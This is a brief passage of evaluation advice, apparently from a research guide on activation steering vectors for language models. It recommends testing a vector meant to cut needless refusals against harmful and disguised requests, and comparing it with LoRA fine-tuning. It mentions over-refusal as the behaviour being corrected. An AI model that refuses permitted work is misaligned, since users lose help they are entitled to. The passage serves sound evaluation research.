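4. Test cases that the model already gets right, especially ones that need the opposite answer. Apply the vector to every input, as one would in practice. Goyal and Daumé distinguish between whether steering changes the intended property and whether it changes only that property. A vector that reduces needless refusals should therefore also face harmful requests, including disguised ones.

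5. Train a LoRA on the same source examples. Give it the same target labels, if any, and an equally thorough search for settings. For steering, compare the two methods at the same level of side effects. If LoRA does as well on the held-out data, the direction may still be worth using because it is cheaper, but not because it generalises better.
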